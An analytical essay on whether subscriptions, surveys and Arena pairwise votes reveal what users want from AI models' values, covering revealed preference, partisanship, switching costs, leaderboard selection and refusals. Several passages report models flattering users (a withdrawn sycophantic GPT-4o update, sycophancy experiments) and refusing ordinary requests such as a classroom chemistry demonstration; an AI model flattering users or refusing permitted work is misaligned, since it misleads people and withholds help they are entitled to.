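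Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In a later chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, he gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and poisons himself. Juliet is alive, so he could have eloped with her, and on Samuelson's approach, his choice shows that he preferred death to eloping. But he would rather have eloped, and took the poison only because he believed she was dead. To infer a preference from a choice, we have to know what the chooser believed.

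*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) sets out and rejects the arguments of those who still defend the idea. They treat a preference as only a pattern in someone's choices. They argue that economists mostly have data on choices, and that any further inference about what is in people's heads could be wrong. This might appeal to a provider that only wants to forecast its sales. Beck replies that a safer inference is little use if the forecasts then fail. He borrows the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will be wrong about what she eats next. Similarly, a provider may conclude from years of subscriptions that people approve of its model's refusals, then lose many subscribers when a newspaper compares the model with others.

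Many economists use "revealed preference" in a weaker sense, to mean inferring preferences from market data together with assumptions about what people believe. Hausman does not object to this. But anyone who infers from a model's market share that users approve of its values then has to assume something about what those users know, and defend that assumption.

### Choosing and endorsing

Fully informed users can also choose things that they don't think best. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, wrote that the point of the revealed preference approach is to assume that choices reveal underlying preferences, not to do without such preferences. He later argued that the assumption often fails, because people act on commitments as well as on concern for their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists traditions, habits and moral maxims as examples, and describes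 a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only her refusal would think that she didn't want an apple. Similarly, a user might give up the assistant that suits her best because her union is boycotting its maker, or keep using a different one purely out of habit.

Some philosophers therefore look to what people would prefer on reflection. Richard Arneson describes these as the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. A man who returns every evening to an assistant that praises his business plans might, on reflection, want one that criticizes them. But the Encyclopedia notes that these preferences are hard to determine, and a company that claims to know them better than its users do could be accused of paternalism.

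A user may not have a settled weight on values. The weighted sum assumes that her overall preference comes from adding up separate preferences over capability, price and values. The Encyclopedia cites researchers who think people often construct their overall preference when asked for it, so that the wording and the setting affect the result. If so, asking the bookkeeper in a survey to weigh a model's stance on abortion against $10 a month may partly create the trade-off the survey measures.

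Hausman also objects that if preferences are only patterns in choices, people have no preferences between options they never get to choose between. By this definition, someone who would like GPT-6 Sol's skills with Claude's way of discussing abortion doesn't prefer that combination to what she has, because no one sells it. A defender of the definition can revise it so that her preference is what she would choose if the combination existed. But nobody can observe a choice she never makes, and the appeal of relying on choices was that they are observable. The obvious way to learn her preference is to ask her, although her answer may also depend on how she wants to appear to the person asking.

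## What users say they choose by, and what market data show

Several researchers have asked people why they use the assistants they do. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed active users of seven assistants in late 2025, recruiting them mostly through Reddit and professional networks. For each assistant they used, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important nine possible reasons were, including value for money, answer quality, speed, and a content policy that suited them.

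ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest (4.06 on average). Claude's users rated its suitability for their work highest (3.84), just ahead of the quality of its answers (3.80). Users of the Chinese assistant DeepSeek rated other people's recommendations highest (4.02). Only users of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated content policy highest (3.69).

Grok's users are the best evidence in this survey that some people choose an assistant for its values. But only 26 of them answered, so their true average rating for content policy could easily be almost half a point higher or lower. They also rated content policy lower than ChatGPT's users rated the interface.

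The survey also asked people to describe in their own words what frustrated them most. Of 170 answers, 38 were about invented facts and 26 were about what the researchers call censorship. That made censorship the second most common complaint, ahead of forgotten instructions and usage limits. Only five answers mentioned sycophancy. Most of the censorship complaints were about ChatGPT and Claude.

This category probably mixes disagreements over values with mistakes by the assistant. A novelist whose assistant won't write a murder scene may object to the company's rules, while a chemistry teacher whose assistant mistakes a classroom demonstration for a bomb has run into an error the company didn't intend. Awan and colleagues sorted the answers themselves, without an independent check, and warn that the counts are rough.

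Frustrated users don't necessarily leave. The questionnaire asked people who had changed their main assistant which one they had left, but not why. It also asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of the 69 who paid for ChatGPT, 44% would keep their plan, 22% would take a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor, and the rest would stop using AI tools. There was no equivalent question about an increase in refusals.

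### Experiments on what users would pay for

In Zou's choice experiment, respondents were willing to pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep the company from training on their conversations. They would pay $9.45 to keep out human reviewers for tasks they considered harmless and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The amount they would pay to avoid sponsored answers hardly changed with the sensitivity of the task.

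Respondents named price as their main reason in 38% of choices, human review in 29%, and sponsored answers and training in 16% each. Zou varied only these four attributes across the plans, so the 38% doesn't show that price matters more to users than capability or the model's values. Zou works for Profound, an AI marketing company, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the survey.

Privacy behavior gives a rough check on the dollar figures. More than 80% of respondents said they worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Around 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider trains on their conversations. People who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleted histories, and knowledge predicted this better than worry did. Zou concludes that users are concerned but lack information.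 The influence could also run the other way, since someone who opens the settings to delete her history may learn about training there. If Zou is right, users may also care about a model's values but lack information about them.

Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, ran a choice experiment with 1,989 Americans on five uses of AI: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. The assistant's purpose affected demand most, and demand was highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the assistant free raised demand sharply, though less so for friendship and romance. Privacy and personalization also affected demand, but the mode of interaction did not.

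Ash and colleagues also asked respondents how interested they thought other people were. The less a purpose appealed to respondents, the more their guesses about others exceeded their own stated interest. The researchers take this as a sign of stigma, meaning that people want some of these uses more than they say. An experiment on values could run into the same problem, because someone who enjoys flattery or wants an assistant that shares an unpopular opinion may not tell a researcher.

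Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a larger experiment, planned for early 2026 with about 5,000 American adults. Each would make ten choices among assistants that differ in performance, access, monthly fee and type of provider. Half of the participants would also see an assistant from the public sector. The design can measure how much people care who runs an assistant when its performance and price stay the same. It would be harder to tell why they care, because participants would not be told whether the public assistant is more neutral or defends the government, and some may expect either.

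These three teams do not include political lean, refusals or principles in the attributes they list. Their experiments therefore measure preferences over price, privacy, purpose and providers, but not how much weight users give to a model's values.

Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, studied writing style, which is closer to a model's character. 117 Americans compared answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 without seeing the models' names. They then chose a model and bid up to $15 for access to it. The average bid was $6.70, and about one in eight people bid nothing. People who rated their chosen model's prose and originality one unit higher bid about 52 cents more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

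This is weak evidence that style has no value. As in the PRISM-X auctions, bidding one's true value was the best strategy in theory, but Karim never carried out the purchases, so participants had little reason to bid carefully. Bids also varied so much that a modest effect would be hard to detect with 117 people.

People who found an answer clear also tended to find it elegant, original and concise, and a single factor accounted for 63% of the variation in the ratings. Karim concludes that users see one general quality rather than separate traits. If they judge values in the same way, a user who finds an assistant competent may also assume that it is fair. But the tasks in this experiment were explaining opportunity cost, writing an email to a manager and choosing between two holidays, so participants didn't see how any model handled a contested question.

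### What people use

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% of whom said they use AI chatbots. The table compares Pew's figures with those from Zou's June survey, which covers only people who use AI assistants. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most of their tasks.

| Assistant | Adults who use it (Gottfried and colleagues) | AI users who used it in the past month (Zou) | AI users who have it as their main assistant (Zou) |
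|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 24% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Copilot | 17% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 8% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude | 6% | 34.1% | 7.0% |

Zou's respondents seem to try more assistants than most users do. By Pew's figures, roughly 12% of chatbot users use Claude (6% out of 49%) and about half use Gemini, compared with 34% and 77% in Zou's survey. The two surveys asked different questions, and the smaller assistants may have grown between February and June. But Pew recruits people by mail from random addresses, while Zou recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Zou adjusted the sample to match AI users in age and education, but that doesn't correct for enthusiasm about AI.

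The assistant people use also depends heavily on the task. Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, although it is the main assistant of only 7% of users. Its share of coding looks more like a response to capability than to values. If people chose Claude mostly for its values, it would probably do best in conversations where values come up, such as personal advice. Coders may still like how Claude behaves, but they would probably choose it for coding anyway.

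Sometimes the user doesn't choose the model. Only 28% of people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan pay for it themselves, and the rest get it through an employer or school. For ChatGPT, 79% of people with a paid plan pay for it themselves. Copilot's numbers therefore reflect what organizations want from a supplier at least as much as what users think of its answers.

Trust doesn't follow market share. In Zou's survey, 59% of the 592 respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT by trust put Claude higher. Claude was in the top three for trust among 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who know it but don't use it. Zou argues that using Claude builds trust in it, but concedes that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it. In that case, a survey of Claude's customers would overstate how much the wider public would trust it after trying it. Zou also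 describes trust as confidence that a provider will handle sensitive information responsibly, which concerns the company's conduct more than the model's values.

### What developers buy

Software developers often pay for models by the token through an *API*, which lets their programs send prompts to a model and receive its answers. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through a single API. Its users can compare prices directly and switch models with little technical effort, so their choices should be better evidence about the models than a consumer's decision to keep a subscription.

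In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) studied where buyers go when a price rises, and in particular whether they switch between open models and closed ones, which only their owners can distribute. The study covered 53 models from 11 providers between August 2025 and February 2026. Lisk counted each provider's models in the same class, such as its flagships, as one product. When a product's price rose by 10%, use of another product of the same type (open or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product of the other type rose by less than 0.1%.

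Even where switching is technically easy, buyers don't treat open and closed models as interchangeable. Lisk cites earlier work by Demirer and colleagues (2025) that also found signs of real differences between models, despite steep falls in price. Lisk's estimates account for price and for a quality score from public votes on models' answers, but not for many other differences. Buyers may want a supplier they can hold liable, distrust Chinese companies, need a particular license, or prefer how one type of model behaves. Lisk also decided in advance to divide the market into open and closed models, and a division by country might fit the data equally well.

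Developers also write their own system prompts. A company building a customer-service bot can tell the model to avoid politics, so it has less reason than the bookkeeper to choose a model for its default manner.

Natural price experiments are rare in this market. Most models kept their launch price, and changes in individual models' prices over time accounted for only about 0.02% of the price variation in the data. Lisk had to combine models into broader products to get enough price movement to study. Part of that movement came from buyers shifting between a provider's models, not from companies changing prices.

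Companies' shares on OpenRouter look quite different from their shares among consumers. Google, xAI and Anthropic were the three largest providers by tokens, yet fewer than 2% of Zou's respondents use xAI's Grok as their main assistant. Token totals don't show how many people use a model, since a few heavy users can account for a large part of the total. Still, price, speed and distribution are more likely to explain the difference than developers liking xAI's values more than consumers do, so market share is weak evidence that users approve of a model's values.

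### Whether people sort by politics

Democrats and Republicans seem to favor the same AI assistants, which would be unlikely if political values drove their choices. They use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 50% and 49% in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues. In late 2025, the market-research firm EMI (2025) found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past month, and that the overall ranking of assistants was the same across political groups. The five-point gap is small compared with the differences between the panels from which EMI drew its respondents, where ChatGPT use ranged from 36% to 71%.

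Sorting could still happen among the smaller assistants, but it would be hard to see in national surveys because few respondents use them. Pew asked only half of its sample about Grok, and the 8% of that half who use it are about 200 people. Age also complicates the comparison. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 10% of adults under 30 use Claude, compared with 1% of those 65 and older. An assistant with young users may therefore have more Democrats among them, whatever its political leaning.

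People who work in politics do seem to divide by party in which AI models they use. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes a survey of campaign professionals in which Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and Grok's users were almost all Republicans. Campaign staff probably care more than most people about what a model says on politics, and they may also worry about how their choice looks to colleagues. But Republicans used AI to create content, such as images and video, at about twice the Democrats' rate, so ChatGPT may appeal to Republican campaigns partly because it generates images.

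Public opinion of AI companies has become more partisan. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024 (Axios, 2026). The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A separate Axios article (2026) put the average gap among the ten highest-rated companies at 2.3 points.

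A company's reputation depends on much more than its model's answers. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, says AI companies other than Anthropic have shifted to the right, and Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured Republicans. A Democrat who thinks less of OpenAI than she did in 2024 may be reacting to its chief executive or to data centers rather than to anything ChatGPT wrote.

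People's opinions of AI companies also don't always match their use of chatbots. In the Pew survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, up from no meaningful gap two years earlier. Yet both groups used chatbots at the same rate. Distrust doesn't seem to have kept many more Democrats than Republicans from using chatbots, though some users may have switched providers, which these totals wouldn't show.

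Party differences in AI use can have causes that have little to do with politics. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used Gallup's surveys of American workers to study how often people use AI at work. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent use. Among workers with similar education, the gap was no longer statistically significant. In the fullest models, which also accounted for occupation and industry, the gap reversed, with Republicans slightly ahead or at least no longer behind. Democrats more often hold jobs in which AI is useful.

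These results concern whether people use AI at all, not which assistant they pick. But a comparison of Claude's and Grok's users would face the same problem, since Claude does well among coders, who differ from other people in age, education and income. Awareness may matter too, since people can't choose an assistant they haven't heard of. Researchers at Caltech found significant differences between the parties in awareness of AI companies, but no major differences for Google, Microsoft or the other large technology firms.

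Many users also have little occasion to be attracted or repelled by an assistant's politics. In a September 2025 Verasight poll, 53% of Americans said they never use language models to inform themselves about politics (*Few Americans use large language models to get political information*). Someone who uses an assistant only for recipes and spreadsheets has little reason to choose it for its politics, even if she is strongly partisan.

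### Why users stay

A user who dislikes her assistant's values may stay because switching costs too much. Suppose our bookkeeper would pay an extra $10 a month for an assistant whose values suit her better, and another provider offers one that is otherwise identical. She expects to spend six hours setting it up for her clients, and her time is worth $30 an hour, so switching would cost her $180 and take 18 months to pay off. If she expects either model to change before then, it makes sense for her to stay with her current assistant.

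Her saved conversations and the assistant's memory of her clients are only part of what makes switching difficult. If she uses projects, which keep the files and instructions for one job together, she would have to upload the files and write the instructions again. She has also learned to phrase requests so that her current assistant gets them right, and may need to phrase them differently for another one.

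When a default assistant is built into her email or office software, using another one takes an extra step every time. Moving her files, by contrast, is a one-time effort that the benefits of switching can eventually outweigh. An employer's default is stronger still, because company rules may forbid her from putting client data into any other assistant.

Users say that habit matters. When Zou asked people how far habit explained their choice of main assistant, those who mainly used Claude gave it the least importance, but even their average was 3.3 out of 5. Those who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching costs (2.9). These answers are self-reported, and someone who has never tried to move her files may misjudge how long it would take.

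The assistant people try first may also shape their preferences. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come to it from another assistant gave it 2.82. The researchers suggest that people judge later assistants against their first one. Selection could also produce this gap, since people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left, while those who started elsewhere may keep ChatGPT only as a backup. Either way, we can't infer from the satisfaction of ChatGPT's long-standing users how people choosing afresh would rate it.

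Awan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that switching costs are negligible, because 82% of their respondents used at least two assistants. Zou similarly found that four in five users had tried a second one. But only 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task, which is a better sign that they rely on more than one. A user who opens a second account also keeps her history in the first. Widespread multi-homing therefore shows that users can easily add an assistant, but they may still find it hard to leave one.

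Multi-homing can hide dissatisfaction from providers. Suppose the bookkeeper keeps paying for Claude but uses a free Grok account for the requests Claude refuses. Anthropic still receives her $20 and counts her as a customer. It may also see fewer refusals in her conversations, because she no longer asks Claude for things she expects it to refuse.

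## What pairwise votes between chatbots measure

A user's choice of subscription depends on their opinion of the model's answers, but also on the price, the company and the effort of leaving. Arena, a website where people vote on answers without being told which model wrote them, removes most of these other factors. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Caoui reports that it had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025.

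A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models picked at random. The answers appear side by side as A and B. The visitor can send follow-up messages before voting, though few people do, and can vote for A, B, a tie or "both bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Researchers call this comparison of two answers to the same prompt a *pairwise vote*.

Blind voting removes some of the factors bundled into a user's choice of model. The voter pays nothing, has no saved history to lose, and can't favor a model because of its maker's politics or because it is built into her email. But each answer still combines capability, style and values, and she votes on all three at once.

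### From votes to a score

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every chatbot a single strength, θ:

probability that A beats B = exp(θ_A) / [exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)]

This is the logit formula again, with a single number for each model, its strength, in place of the weighted sum of capability, price and match. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The formula can compare two models that never appeared in the same vote. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A would beat C.

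Arena then converts the strengths into scores that look like chess ratings. On the chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so

probability that A beats B = 1 / [1 + 10^(−lead/400)]

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes that choose a winner, and one with a 20-point lead should win about 53%.

Because each model gets only one score, votes from people who want opposite values can cancel out, as they nearly did in the earlier choice experiment example. With three models, the majority's preferences can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) looked at how often two groups of Arena voters prefer opposite models from the same pair, and found substantial disagreement.

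### What moves the votes

Caoui's draft of December 2025 uses English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what voters like. In his model, a voter's utility from an answer has four parts:

utility = features of the answer + abilities of the model + leftover quality + chance

The features include length, lists, tables, bold text, reading difficulty, and whether the tone is cheerful or hesitant. The abilities are measured mainly by scores on standard tests. Voters can weigh these differently, and the weights also vary by prompt, since a table helps someone comparing phones more than someone who wants a poem. A voter marks both answers as bad if neither meets her minimum standard.

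How much ability mattered depended more on the prompt than on the voter. For formatting, readability and tone, the reverse was true.

Caoui then estimated how much users gained as new models came out between July 2024 and July 2025. The average user's benefit rose by 38% if users pick the best model for every prompt, and by 54% if each user sticks with one provider. To separate style from intelligence, he recalculated the gain as if the 2025 models had kept the average style of the 2024 ones. If users pick the best model for every prompt, 61% of the gain remained, which he credits to greater intelligence. For coding, 71% remained. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for more of the gain in practical guidance, such as advice on a fitness plan. Their share was 44% if users pick the best model for every prompt and 47% if they stick with one provider.

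None of Caoui's variables measures a model's values, whether through its refusals, its political lean or which aims it prioritizes when they conflict. The nearest, cheerfulness and hesitancy, reveal little about those values. A value that nearly all voters liked could raise a model's leftover quality, but if voters were divided over it, most of its effect would end up in the chance term. The split between intelligence and style therefore doesn't show that values were unimportant.

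Arena's voters also include many researchers and engineers. About 21% of English prompts on Arena concern mathematics or coding, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Caoui adjusts for this difference in topics but can't adjust for differences in taste between engineers and other people who ask the same question.

### Style control

Arena can also rank models with *style control*, which tries to remove the effect of length and formatting. It adds the differences between the two answers to the formula and gives them their own weights:

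log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + w × (difference in style)

The strengths then estimate how the models would do if they wrote at the same length and with the same formatting.

Answer length can affect votes a lot. Caoui estimates that the weight on length is about 0.69 per standard deviation, which is roughly 1,200 tokens. A voter with average tastes would choose an answer that much longer over an otherwise equal one two times out of three, an advantage of about 120 points on the Elo scale used in chess. He also found that Claude models wrote relatively short answers, while xAI's and Google's models wrote the longest. Style control should therefore tend to help Claude and hurt Grok and Gemini.

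Adjusting for length and formatting may also discount some real merit. Caoui warns that longer answers are often more complete, so some of the votes that seem to favor length are probably votes for completeness. The adjustment doesn't remove the effect of a model's values either, though it could hide a little of it. Refusals are usually short, so when a refusal loses, the formula may attribute part of the loss to its length.

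### Who votes

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tried to get a more representative group of voters. All three work for Prolific, the paid-survey website, which supplied the participants. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the US and Britain from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country, and had them compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topic, sent at least three messages to both models at once, and then said which model was better overall and on four qualities.

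Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and older. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each group made only about 2,000 comparisons among 28 models. PRISM, an earlier dataset that Petrova and colleagues cite, had already argued for collecting votes from a diverse group of people.

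The small shift between political groups fits the survey evidence that Democrats and Republicans mostly use the same assistants. It doesn't show that they want the same political answers, because participants could talk about anything. Health, sports, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects, and a participant who asks about cooking doesn't learn the model's position on immigration.

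HUMAINE's best evidence on values comes from ties. One of the four qualities was "Trust, Ethics & Safety", which covered reliability and transparency as well as ethical conduct. Participants called a tie on this quality 65% of the time, but an overall tie only 10% of the time. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner while seeing no difference in trust, ethics or safety. Their overall votes must have depended mostly on other things.

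The models may really have been alike in this respect. Petrova and colleagues think it more likely that open-ended conversations don't reliably bring out such differences, and they recommend testing models on sensitive topics and high-stakes advice. They seem right, given what people talked about.

### Building models for the voters

Providers cite Arena rankings in their announcements, so they have a reason to build models that Arena voters will like. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena battles and found that the site let a few providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

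Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's strength, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level.

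Arena disputes the size of the effect. A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the paper's simulation modeled Arena's scoring incorrectly, and that in a proper simulation of 50 identical versions the scores hardly differed. Both sides could be right about identical copies, since luck matters less as a model collects more votes. Singh and colleagues also weaken their case by giving two figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

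LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also objects that the paper undercounts open models, which LMArena puts at 40.9%. The disagreement seems to be mostly about labels. The paper attributes 29.7% of LMArena's data to models with downloadable parameters and another 8.9% to fully open-source models, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Arena also said it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this misses the main problem, because a provider can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest.

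His point matters more for values than the argument about luck. Real versions differ, and the winner may have different values from the others. If voters slightly favor the version that agrees with them, a provider that selects by votes will release a more agreeable model, perhaps without meaning to. More votes would make this selection more precise.

Providers can also train on what Arena's users ask, which can apparently make a model much better at pleasing those voters without making it much better at other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test designed to resemble Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little.

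### Votes against refusals

A refusal is the clearest expression of a model's values that a voter is likely to see. Caoui doesn't label refusals, so his estimates can't show how often voters see them or how much they count against a model. But about three-quarters of the English prompts ask for information, writing, code or mathematics, and most such requests give a model little reason to refuse.

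If refusals are rare, even a harsh penalty for them would have little effect on the ranking. Suppose a model refuses in 2 of every 100 battles and wins only a tenth of those, while winning half of the rest. It would win 49.2% of its battles overall, which would lower its score by about 6 points, much less than the 17-point gap Singh and colleagues found between two copies of the same model. A provider could therefore make its model noticeably stricter or more permissive, and no one could tell from its score.

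Some refusals can't affect the ranking. If both models decline to write a phishing email and the voter marks both as bad, neither gains on the other. A restriction that all providers share therefore doesn't lower any provider's ranking on Arena, however much users resent it.

When a refusal loses, the voter may have objected to the model's values or just wanted the work done. To separate these motives, a researcher could compare votes on a model that says it won't summarize an article because the subject is too sensitive with votes on one that says it can't open the link. Neither gives the voter a summary, so if the first loses more often, the difference is a better measure of voters' objection to the policy than the refusal's overall loss rate.

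This comparison would still leave out everyone except the person who typed the prompt. A man who asks for help tracking his ex-girlfriend's phone will probably vote for the model that helps him, and she doesn't get a vote even though she has a much bigger stake in the answer.

### Whether people want flattery

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025. Providers that train on users' judgments could make the same mistake if users reward flattery, but the evidence on whether users do so is mixed.

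Some research suggests that people like agreement. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junlong Li and others, which found that people are less sensitive to errors and favor answers that match their own stance. In a 2026 experiment by Sun and Wang, people trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them without flattering them.

Caoui found that Arena's voters slightly prefer, on average, answers with a positive tone, such as ones that call a question insightful. But tastes varied widely, and his estimates imply that roughly 55% of voters lean toward such answers and 45% lean away from them. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% in mid-2024 to 18% in mid-2025. An answer with a positive tone isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a model can praise a question and then explain why the user is wrong.

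*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, provides the strongest evidence that users don't want more flattery. In their experiment, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then spent a few minutes talking to an ordinary chatbot, and for others to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

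Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this difference could more easily be due to chance than the other two. These effects are very small. By comparison, getting GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised usefulness ratings by 0.18 points and made participants more than 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. The experiment is good evidence that people don't crave ever more flattery, but it doesn't show that they strongly dislike it.

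The studies could disagree because they start from different levels of sycophancy. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models, every one supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it. Their experiment therefore compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. Other researchers have compared a wider range, such as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), who tested a sycophantic chatbot against one instructed to be the opposite in conversations about personal conflicts. People could prefer an agreeable chatbot to both a blunt one and a fawning one.

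The appeal of flattery also depends on the subject. Praise doesn't help someone who wants the right number for a tax bill, but someone who has just argued with her sister may want to hear that she was right. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery could have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is at stake, which was seldom true of their tasks.

The format of the test could also change the result. An Arena voter sees two answers together, so she can notice when only one agrees with her. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to one chatbot at a time. Without a less flattering answer to compare, they may have taken the chatbot's agreement for an honest opinion.

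Users may also fail to notice when flattery makes a chatbot less helpful. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate. The more sycophantic one helped them less, though this difference wasn't always statistically significant. It also made them more certain of their choices. A person who feels surer after talking to a chatbot has little reason to rate it lower, even if it gave her worse advice.

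### From one answer to years of use

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. This criticism is a little too harsh where voters can check the answer, for example by running code. It is more convincing for values, because a voter usually can't tell from one answer how a model will behave across many conversations.

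Suppose a contested question comes up in one of every hundred conversations. Someone who casts ten votes on Arena has about a 10% chance of seeing one. If she has five conversations a day with her own assistant, she will see about 18 a year. A tendency in how a model answers these questions could therefore come up too rarely to affect her votes but still bother her regularly once she has chosen that model.

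The bookkeeper may also want different things from a single answer and from a general policy. If she asks for a letter to the tax office that leaves out an awkward fact, she may well vote for the model that writes it without comment. But she might not want her new employee to get the same help, or to depend for years on an assistant that never warns her. Her vote covers only the one letter, so to learn which policy she prefers, a researcher would have to show her how each model treats many such requests, including other people's.

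Votes can provide useful evidence about values when researchers choose the prompts. They can ask people with known political views to compare answers about abortion, as in studies where people rate political answers, and learn which answers each side finds fair. If they also match the answers for length and accuracy, style and capability can't explain much of the result. Researchers would learn which answer people prefer on first reading, but not whether those people would still want it after a year.

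Learning that would take a longer trial, in which people used each model for months without knowing its name. They would see more of its refusals and flattery, but they would also get used to it, so it would be hard to tell whether they had come to approve of its values or had stopped noticing them.

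## Why a model's values are hard for users to observe

Most people learn about an assistant by using it for their own work, and how much they learn depends on what they want to know. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, such as desks, which buyers can judge before they pay, from *experience goods*, such as haircuts, which they can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni later added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. For example, after a mechanic replaces a part, the driver knows that the car runs, but not whether the part needed replacing.

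An AI model has attributes of all three kinds. The bookkeeper can look up the price of Claude Pro. She can find out in an afternoon whether it writes correct spreadsheet formulas. After a year of chats she may feel that it is even-handed, but to check she would have to know what it tells people who disagree with her.

Some values are easier to observe than others. A user notices a refusal as soon as it happens, although she may not know whether another assistant would have refused too. Flattery is harder to spot, because it can pass for an honest opinion. Expertise also affects what users can observe. A tax lawyer can tell that a letter drafted by a model leaves out something important, even if the client who signs it can't.

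### How many questions it would take

Suppose one model refuses 10% of contested requests and another refuses 20%. A user who wants to tell them apart from their answers needs enough requests to rule out luck. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of requests per model is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

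where p and q are the two refusal rates. For 10% and 20%, n is about 200.

If 2% of her messages were contested, she would have to send each model about 10,000 messages. Usage data suggest a slightly higher share. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used two AI models to classify what users wrote in 4.3 million public chatbot conversations. Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations and, by the paper's totals, in about 3.2% of the messages. At that rate, she would need about 6,200 messages per model. OpenAI reported that 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. An average user would therefore need more than four and a half years with each model, and the provider would probably have replaced it by then.

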